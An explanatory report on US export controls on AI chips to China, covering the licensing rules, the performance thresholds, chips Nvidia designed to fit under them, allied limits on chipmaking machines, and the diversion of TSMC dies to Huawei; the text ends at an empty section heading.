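# US export controls on AI chips and the dispute over closing China's routes around them

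## AI chips, computing power and how American export law works

Export controls are laws that bar companies from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to certain buyers, without their government's permission. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit which AI chips Chinese companies may buy. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. The controls are meant to preserve the American lead in the computing power that advanced AI needs. Companies and smugglers have found ways around each limit. Nvidia redesigned chips to fit under the limits, smugglers carried others into China, and Chinese firms rented chips abroad or trained their models on the outputs of American models. Officials, companies and members of Congress still disagree about whether to close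 those routes or to sell China more chips openly.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. To answer a question, a computer multiplies and adds these numbers billions of times for each word. Most of the multiplications do not depend on each other's results, so a computer can do many at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images, suit this work because they do thousands of calculations side by side, while an ordinary processor does a few in quick succession. Most AI chips are GPUs or closely related designs. The parameters also have to reach the arithmetic units fast enough to keep them busy, so the chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right next to the processor.

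Training sets the model's parameters. The developer starts with more or less random numbers, has the model predict the next word in a vast collection of text, measures how wrong each prediction is, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this across trillions of words would take a single chip centuries, so developers split the job among thousands of chips. These exchange results constantly and run "full tilt", sometimes for weeks, according to TechSpot. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 25,000 GPUs to train. It also cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions of chips by 2030 if recent growth continues.

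Running a trained model, called inference, does not change its parameters. Each answer takes little computing compared with training, as the analyst Alvin Nguyen explained in ABC News' *Nvidia rivals focus on building a different kind of chip*. But a popular service produces an enormous number of answers, and Deloitte reported that inference was widely expected to overtake training as the main use of AI computing in 2026. In a country short of AI chips, laboratories train fewer or smaller models, and companies can serve fewer customers with the models they have.

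Computing power is usually called "compute". Counting chips is a poor way to measure it, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, instead converts chips into H100-equivalents based on their arithmetic speed, so a chip half as fast as an Nvidia H100 counts as half of one. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two fleets with equal totals may perform differently. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the group's world total passed 15 million in January 2026, and those chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. The distinction matters for China because a firm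 in Beijing can use chips that someone else owns in another country.

### Who makes the chips, and where

Nvidia designs the H200, a successor to the H100, in the United States, using specialised design software that comes largely from American companies such as Cadence. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' chips. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The H200s that Washington cleared for sale to China in 2026 go from Taiwanese fabrication sites to the United States and then to China, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff.

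TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which shine light through a patterned mask onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that produce it. ASML and two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, make the older deep ultraviolet machines. American companies supply much of the other factory equipment, which lays down thin films of material and etches them away. The memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American firm Micron is the third supplier.

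Finished chips go to a server assembler, which mounts several of them in one machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta do most of this work, in factories in several countries, and the American company Supermicro is another large assembler. A data centre houses thousands of these servers and supplies their electricity. The United States has more data centre capacity than any other country, but data centres can be built wherever there is power. Cloud customers then rent computing time over a network and may never learn which building the chips are in.

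China has companies at most of these steps. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC manufactures them, and Changxin Memory Technologies is trying to make HBM. But China lacks the best equipment, above all the extreme ultraviolet machines. The supply chain for advanced chips therefore runs through the United States and its allies and partners Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and none of the five can easily do without the others. The Taiwanese factory uses American software and machines, and American lawyers have based a claim of jurisdiction over its products on that fact.

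### The legal tools

The legal authority for US controls on AI chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods and technology, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on why BIS controls the item and where it is going. The law still applies after an item leaves the United States, both to a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and to a transfer between two parties within one country. BIS can act quickly because the act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments. Several of its chip rules took effect on the day it published them.

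The basic tool is a licence requirement, which obliges a seller to get the government's permission before a sale. In the spring of 2025 BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they would need licences to sell to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that BIS withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The software was still as useful to Chinese chip designers as it had been in the spring. Some former officials object to trading controls for concessions in this way.

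An application's chance of success depends on the standard that officials apply to it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, which some lawyers describe as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts and may still refuse. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from the first standard to the second on 15 January 2026. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, assuming that companies seldom apply for licences they expect officials to refuse. The change covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau who met a list of conditions. The presumption of denial still applied to a Chinese company that wanted the chip for a data centre in a third country, and to anyone reexporting it to China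 from abroad.

The Entity List names companies that may not receive American-controlled items without a licence, even items that other customers in the same country can buy freely. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, adds a company by majority vote but removes one only unanimously. To add a company, it needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so, a much lower standard than proof in court. Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment as well as chips, was added in May 2019 with 68 of its affiliates inside and outside China. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited a federal indictment that accused Huawei of offences including causing American goods and financial services to be supplied to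 Iran without a licence. No court had decided those charges. Suppliers then needed a licence to send Huawei any item covered by American export law, and applications faced a presumption of denial.

Companies can get around a list of names by using other names. BIS added 46 more Huawei affiliates in August 2019 and another 38 a year later, bringing the total to 153 Huawei entities, because it reasoned that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the restrictions. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS did not list Honor, which resumed technology licensing and partnerships with American and other foreign firms. Suppliers that deal with listed buyers can face serious consequences. In July 2025, Cadence pleaded guilty over sales of design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology,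 which had been on the list since 2015. The Congressional Research Service puts the penalties at about $213 million.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. The October 2022 rules included one for supercomputers. Under it, a seller might need a licence for an item going into a Chinese supercomputer even if the same item could go to another Chinese customer without one, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a client notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Whether the control applies depends on what the seller knows. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot escape the control by declining to ask awkward questions. But a seller's awareness can be hard to prove, and the Congressional Research Service lists the knowledge standard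 among the limits on companies' liability.

These controls apply to a chip made in Taiwan only if American law covers the chip. Sometimes it does because the chip contains more than a small share of American content. The stronger legal basis is the foreign direct product rule, which puts goods made abroad under American export law if American technology was used to make them. Huawei's 2019 listing cut the company off from American suppliers, but a foreign foundry could still manufacture chips for it. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that Huawei had designed itself, if the foundry relied on certain American technology or equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by others, and public comments on the rule raised the problem of such gaps.

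BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) closed this gap in August 2020. The rule covers chips made abroad in plants whose essential equipment was produced with certain American technology or software. The seller needs an American licence if Huawei is a party to the sale, or if the chip will go into something that Huawei makes or orders. It makes no difference who designed the chip or whether the equipment was built in the United States. Since every advanced foundry used American equipment, the rule covered TSMC's sales to Huawei, although the buyer, seller and factory were all outside the United States. One company asked how it could "delve that deeply" into its customers' supply chains, and BIS referred it to the same knowledge standard. A foundry that ignored the rule risked penalties and the loss of its supply of American machines. BIS has since applied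 the method to advanced AI chips in general, and the version in force in late 2026 applies to them whatever their destination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Using a chip without owning it

All these tools govern the movement of goods, software and technology. Renting time on a distant computer need not move any of them to the customer. In October 2008 a company asked whether cloud computing counted as an export, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider did not have to ask its customer's nationality. The exception applied to anyone who knew that the service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, which does not include training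 a commercial AI model. A Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) letter about software in the cloud referred back to this position.

The answer was reasonable for 2009, when few people thought of rented computing as a strategic good. But once Washington wanted to deny China advanced chips, it meant that a data centre outside China could lawfully import Nvidia's best chips and use them for a Chinese company that could not have imported any itself. BIS adopted a rule on this practice, known as remote access, only in November 2026. The rule still regulates chip exports: an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

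### What the controls are for

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave the best-known statement of the controls' purpose three weeks before the first chip limits. The United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) declared that approach out of date and said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine as evidence that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces in the field.

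Seeking the largest possible lead is much more ambitious than keeping a fixed gap of two generations. A fixed gap lets the seller release older chips as newer ones arrive, but the new goal gives no obvious point at which to release any. It also doesn't specify what the lead should be in. CSIS argues that the aim is to lead in AI, with chips as the means, and that a country's total computing power is the wrong measure. The important question, in its view, is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the leading American ones, which it might do while remaining far behind in total computing power.

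The underlying disagreement over the policy is whether denying China chips keeps it behind or pushes it to build its own. Those who favour selling say that Chinese firms with access to American chips will go on depending on them, and that denial gives Huawei a protected market. When BIS relaxed the H200 policy, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Opponents answer that every chip sold meets a need China cannot yet meet itself, and that China was set on self-reliance anyway. The timing supports their last point, since Beijing adopted its plan for a world-leading semiconductor industry, covering every part of the supply chain by 2030, in 2014, eight years before the first limits on AI chips.

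It is unclear from the dates how much the controls have sped up China's development of its own chips. A government can want domestic chips for years while its companies buy better foreign ones, and a ban gives those companies a reason to switch even if the government's plan stays the same. The two effects may also come at different times. CSIS expects China to get by for a while on modified, smuggled and domestic chips, then struggle as leading models come to need millions of them, unless it finds a way to build AI with far less hardware.

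## 2019 to 2023: the first chip limits and the chips built to fit under them

### Huawei loses its foundry

The first limits applied to one company, Huawei. It went on the Entity List in May 2019 but could still have TSMC make the chips it designed until May 2020, when BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to those chips. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), which sets out that change, includes testing machines in the factory equipment that can bring a chip under American law. It also covers the chip's design if Huawei's engineers used certain American design software.

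Foundries could keep shipping chips they had begun making for Huawei before 15 May, but only until 14 September. Huawei received only 8.8 million of the 15 million chips it had ordered on TSMC's advanced 5-nanometre process, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. When BIS widened the rule in August, it also let a temporary licence for some dealings with Huawei expire, as the lawyers Best, Dayanim and colleagues noted in *Commerce Simplifies—but Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei* (2020).

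The rule had cut Huawei off from TSMC without any change in Taiwanese law, but it applied only to Huawei and its listed affiliates. Chinese firms not on the list could still order AI chips from TSMC or buy Nvidia's best chips.

### The rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its chip limits from a named company to all of China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required sellers to get a licence before sending chips above a set performance level to any buyer in China, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. A new foreign direct product rule applied the limit to such chips made abroad, using the method BIS had developed for Huawei.

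BIS justified the limit on military and human rights grounds, saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and track its own citizens. The limit also covered civilian buyers. BIS later explained that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and military research, made it hard to identify purchases that would stay civilian. One public commenter objected that Chinese weapons run mostly on older chips made in China. BIS replied that some of these weapons may, but that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers used to design them, depend on advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

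A chip needed a licence only if it reached both a threshold for arithmetic speed and a threshold for the links that carry data between chips. BIS measured speed by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers, which is how many binary digits the chip uses for each. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reached with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length makes the two speeds comparable, since AI chips typically do half as many operations per second when the numbers are twice as long. The threshold for links was 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions but excluding links to memory.

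The rule was narrow because it covered only chips that reached both limits, one on arithmetic speed and one on the speed of links to other chips. Large training runs need fast links as well as fast arithmetic, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. A limit on arithmetic speed alone would also have covered graphics cards for gamers, and a limit on links alone could have covered networking chips that do little arithmetic. But requiring both also meant that a designer could avoid the licence requirement by keeping a chip below either limit, however far it exceeded the other.

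### The A800 and H800

Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between its chips to fit under the export limits. It already had a reason to look for a substitute chip, because an earlier government order had restricted its sales to China and Russia. About $400 million of Chinese sales in a single quarter were at risk, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*.

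The A100, the predecessor of the H100, had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Its replacement for China, the A800, had links of 400, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600, but Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia also said that production had begun in the third quarter. Its own third quarter ended on 31 October, so production began within about three weeks of the rule, and possibly before it. The large Chinese server makers Inspur and H3C were soon building the A800 into their machines.

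Nvidia then made the same kind of change to the H100. *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* reported that the resulting H800 had restrictions similar to those of the A800, which differed from the A100 only in its links.

Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the A800, with its slower links between chips, was a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips. But slower links delay only the exchange of results. Each chip calculates as fast as before, and engineers can offset part of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. A year later BIS concluded that some chips outside its rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It did not name them, but the description fits the A800 and H800.

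### The rule of October 2023

BIS released its revision on 17 October 2023. It removed the link threshold for AI chips (National Law Review, *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions*, 2023) and kept the speed threshold of 4,800. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*.

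The revised rule calls the measure of speed total processing performance (TPP) and defines it exactly. AI arithmetic consists mainly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, over and over. TPP is the number of these steps that a chip can do per second, in trillions, times two, times the bit length. The factor of two is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice TPP is the speed on a manufacturer's data sheet times the bit length. If a chip works with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts.

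BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each stayed under a TPP of 4,800. The area includes only processor silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon made with older, flat transistors.

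For chips designed or sold for data centres, the two measures produce these limits on sales to China:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | notice to BIS |

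A notice requirement is lighter than a licence requirement. The seller tells BIS before the first shipment, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a licence. Removing the link threshold would have meant that some fast gaming cards needed licences, so BIS exempted consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800 and required only notice for faster ones.

The revision also covered purchases made outside China. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence for any controlled chip that it knows is going to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China. The requirement applies worldwide, so a supplier needs a licence to sell to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Germany but not to a German company there.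 The rule also covers companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023). Its enforcement became a separate dispute in 2025 and 2026.

BIS also required licences for exports to a wider group of countries, because it feared that chips would go on to China from there. It expected to approve applications for most of these countries unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company. It added two Chinese AI chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, so that foreign foundries would need licences to make their chips, much as TSMC had needed licences to make Huawei's.

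Renting computing time remained legal. The headquarters rule applied to a Chinese company that owned a data centre abroad, but not to one that rented time in somebody else's. One comment on the 2022 rule had warned that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked cloud companies for ideas.

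### Working out TPP for the H100, H800 and H20

Nvidia had a new chip for China, the H20, within weeks of the revised rule. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* on 9 November that the company already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. They had thought the rule closed every loophole. The H20 went on sale later than expected, in small batches in early 2024 and more widely from the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*.

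The published figures show how closely Nvidia fitted the chip to the rule. Nvidia lists a top speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the most powerful version of the H100. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. The rule counts the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, or 1,979 trillion, according to a footnote on Nvidia's data sheet. Multiplying that by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit speed is half the 8-bit speed, about 989.5 trillion, and multiplying it by 16 gives the same TPP.

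TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts the H100's performance density at 19.4. Dividing the chip's total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 by that density gives a die area of about 816 square millimetres. The H100's TPP and performance density are each more than three times the permitted level.

If the H800 differs from the H100 only in its links, its TPP and density are the same. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had also reduced the processing performance of the A800 and H800, and discussed this in connection with the limit on Chinese supercomputers, which is measured in 64-bit arithmetic. A cut in 64-bit speed would not change the H800's TPP, because the rule takes the highest result across bit lengths, and the H100's 64-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second gives only 4,288. Even at a third of the H100's 8-bit speed, the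 H800 would have had a TPP of nearly 5,300 and needed a licence.

The H20 does 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,368. TweakTown reported that it uses the H100's silicon and has a performance density of 2.9, which implies the same area as the H100, about 816 square millimetres.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
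| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Links, gigabytes per second | 900 | under 600 | 900 |
| Sale to China, October 2022 rule | licence | free | free |
| Sale to China, October 2023 rule | licence | licence | free |

The H20 stayed clear of the licence limits and narrowly avoided the requirement to notify BIS. With its density of 2.9, it would have required notice at a TPP of 2,400, and its TPP is 2,368. It does 296 trillion operations per second, and 300 trillion would have brought it to that threshold. A density limit of 3.2 also applies at its TPP, and the H20 is just below it. The L2 does 193 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,544, below the 1,600 at which the limits begin. Patel and colleagues described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

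The limits on performance density made this expensive. A 400-square-millimetre chip as fast as the H20 would have a density of exactly 5.92 and need a licence. To stay below 3.2 at that speed, a chip must be larger than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia therefore had to use about as much silicon for each H20 as for an H100, even though the H20 had only 15% of the H100's computing speed.

Cutting an H100 design into quarters would not have helped either. Each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, and four of them would together equal the original. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4.

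After the link threshold was removed, Nvidia had no reason to slow the links between chips, and the H20's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's.

### Why the H20 was good at running models

Neither version of the rule limited how fast a chip can read its own memory. The 2022 threshold for links explicitly excluded connections to memory, and TPP counts only arithmetic. Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. The H20 holds 96 gigabytes and reads 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, according to Tom's Hardware.

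For inference, the speed at which a chip reads from memory can matter more than the speed of its arithmetic. A language model generates its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. It then does only about two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers fills 70 gigabytes. To produce each word, an H100 at full speed takes about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the 140 billion operations, so its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. An H20 takes about half a millisecond for the arithmetic, nearly seven times as long, but it produces each word sooner because it reads the parameters in 17.5 milliseconds. Its memory is 19% faster than the H100's, which is close to the speed advantage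 of over 20% that Patel and colleagues reported for the H20 in running language models.

The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use a service at once. A chip can process several users' requests together, reading the parameters once for all of them, but it has to do the arithmetic for each. In this example the H100 overtakes the H20 at around 44 simultaneous users, and with 300 it is more than six times as fast. The calculation leaves out the text of each conversation, which the chip must also store in memory and read. The H20 therefore compares better with the H100 in long conversations than these figures indicate.

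Training is limited by the chip's arithmetic speed even more than the busy service is, because the chip processes thousands of words together and uses each parameter it reads in thousands of operations. A laboratory would need about 6,700 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s. An H20 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, so the H20s would also use nearly four times as much electricity.

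The same division explains why Chinese companies wanted the H20 even though Huawei was selling chips that calculated faster. Tom's Hardware listed Huawei's Ascend 910B at 390 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, against 148 trillion for the H20. But the Ascend read its memory at only 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half the H20's speed. On paper, this made the Huawei chip better for training and the H20 better for answering users.

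### Whether to keep moving the limits

Nvidia broke no rule with the A800, H800 or H20. Critics of the controls could take the episode as proof that a company will always design around a limit. BIS publishes a limit, engineers design a chip just below it, and the buyer gets most of what BIS meant to deny. Public commenters on the 2022 rule had already warned of other harms. One said that the rule had given Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials a significant boost, and another that the foreign direct product rules would lead foreign manufacturers to remove American technology from their products.

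Supporters could answer that BIS had chosen the wrong measure in 2022 and then corrected it. The figures for training support them, since the H800 kept all of the arithmetic performance that TPP measures, while the H20 lost 85% of it. Critics have the better case on inference, because the H20 could outperform the chip that BIS had banned.

BIS promised to keep reviewing the controls, including numerical limits that might need changing over time, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted press reports that updates would come at least once a year. Even yearly updates leave buyers a lot of time to buy chips before the limits change. When companies asked for longer notice before new rules took effect, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Yet the A800 and H800 were on sale without a licence for much of the year between the two rules, and the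 chips already in China stayed there after the limits changed.

Exporters would struggle to follow a less exact rule, though it would be harder to design chips around. They had complained that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation" and that they could not tell how to calculate a chip's speed. BIS responded with the TPP formula, which made compliance simpler but also let Nvidia work out exactly how fast the H20 could be. The chip needed no export licence until April 2025, about 17 months after its specifications became public.

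## 2023 to 2024: allied controls on chipmaking machines, and what China can make itself

A limit on finished chips achieves little if the buyer can make equivalent chips at home. The rule of October 2022 therefore also covered chipmaking machines, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. But American companies supply only part of the equipment. The lithography machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in several other kinds of machine. Most HBM comes from South Korea. If Washington had acted alone, foreign rivals could have taken many of the Chinese customers that American toolmakers had to give up.

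China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign toolmakers such as ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firm Applied Materials, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel that argues for tighter controls. Five Chinese companies already under American restrictions ranked among the toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024.

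### Making chips without extreme ultraviolet light

The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how fine its lines can be. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light of 193 nanometres and pass it through a film of water to sharpen the image. These machines cannot print the finest lines of a "7-nanometre" chip in one exposure. (The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and newer generations have lower numbers.) Instead, the factory splits the pattern into two or more coarser ones and prints them in turn, aligning each with the last to within a few nanometres.

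TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, later did the same. But every extra exposure takes machine time and adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, any of which can ruin a chip. If a process has 100 delicate steps and each leaves 99.5% of the chips intact, about 61% of the chips survive. With 150 such steps, about 47% do.

Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are larger. A common approximation for the yield, the share of chips that work, is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of one-square-centimetre phone chips would work, but only 30% of six-square-centimetre AI chips. Manufacturers salvage some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts. *China’s drive toward self-reliance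 in artificial intelligence*, a study from the German research institute MERICS, notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B has fewer processing cores than the TSMC-made chip it replaced, despite being larger, and takes this as a sign of production limits at SMIC.

The first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep EUV machines out of China, and that ban has held. The House committee says the ban is why China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale, and concludes that countrywide bans work. EUV was an unusually easy case, though, because ASML, the only supplier, had never delivered one to China. Chinese factories therefore had no EUV machines to maintain, copy or upgrade, whereas they already had many DUV machines.

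### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to in 2023

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on chipmaking machines in January 2023 but never published it. Japan and the Netherlands then each wrote their own rules, without naming China. In July, Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography, cleaning, etching and depositing material. In September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards.

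The Dutch rule left out two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, although a factory can make 7-nanometre chips with them through repeated exposures. ASML could also keep shipping many of the newer machines until the end of 2023 under licences it already held. In October 2023 the United States claimed jurisdiction over the older models bound for advanced Chinese factories, on the ground that they contained American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of these models a year later.

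Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while sales were still allowed. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Weak orders from other countries explain some of that rise, but China still has the machines. The committee blames the Biden administration for restricting sales to particular factories instead of seeking a countrywide ban. The factory-level restrictions let a Chinese factory that was not known to make advanced chips buy machines that were barred to those that were.

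The allies also did not restrict most servicing. Americans had needed a licence to support advanced Chinese factories since October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese engineers faced no equivalent ban. These machines need a steady supply of parts, repairs and software updates. The committee cites a *Financial Times* report from December 2025 that Chinese factories were improving older ASML machines with parts from the secondary market and engineers from other companies, well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production. American officials can do little to check, because they need Chinese permission for an inspection, which can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort them.

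The Dutch and Japanese governments both had a lot to lose. ASML dominates the Dutch technology industry, and China was one of the largest markets for Tokyo Electron and Japan's other toolmakers. They also risked retaliation. Days after the Dutch published their rule, Beijing announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics that come mostly from China.

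### The rule of December 2024

By late 2024 American officials had found that Chinese factories were still buying machines made outside the United States with American technology. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) controlled more kinds of machine and added two foreign direct product rules. One applies to certain advanced machines going anywhere in China. The other covers a wider range of machines and parts, but only when they are going to particular companies on the Entity List that make, or might make, advanced chips. BIS added 140 entities to that list at the same time.

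The second rule can cover a machine built without American tools if it contains even one chip from a factory that uses them. BIS reasoned that American tools are so common in chip factories that a seller should presume any chip came from such a factory. A Korean cleaning machine with a single Taiwanese controller chip could therefore need an American licence.

BIS exempted exporters in 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from most of this, unless the exporter had a Chinese parent company. South Korea and Taiwan were not among the 33. Exporters in unlisted countries could escape the rule for machines going anywhere in China if their own government adopted equivalent controls. This gave governments a reason to write their own controls. But BIS justified the list by noting that the listed governments had the authority to control the machines, and it did not require the Netherlands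 or Japan to match the American rules. Where Dutch or Japanese rules were narrower, the exemption preserved the difference.

The rule also restricted HBM for the first time. China made almost none of its own. BIS set the limit at 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of memory, which every HBM product on the market exceeded. The rule covered Samsung and SK Hynix because their factories use American machines, and it gave them no exemption like the one for toolmakers. The control applied to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still sell China the H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM already attached.

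BIS released the rule on 2 December 2024, but suppliers did not have to comply with the memory controls until 31 December. That left time for the stockpiling that BIS had warned of a year earlier. According to MERICS, Huawei reportedly stockpiled a significant amount of South Korean memory before the controls began. Those stocks became important to Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

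Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC since 2020, but in October 2024 researchers took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made the main processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The House Select Committee on the CCP says that TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei, and no court has ruled on the matter. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and, according to the committee, has faced a possible $1 billion penalty.

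A foundry may know little about what a customer's chip is for. In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a suspected controlled AI chip, whatever the customer told them. A designer could avoid this warning sign by ordering a smaller die and having another company package several together with memory. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits, but the warning sign did not cover them. Foundries could not always check the design themselves, because some contracts barred them from analysing confidential files, and it is hard to work out how fast a finished chip will be even from a full design file.

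### The foundry rule

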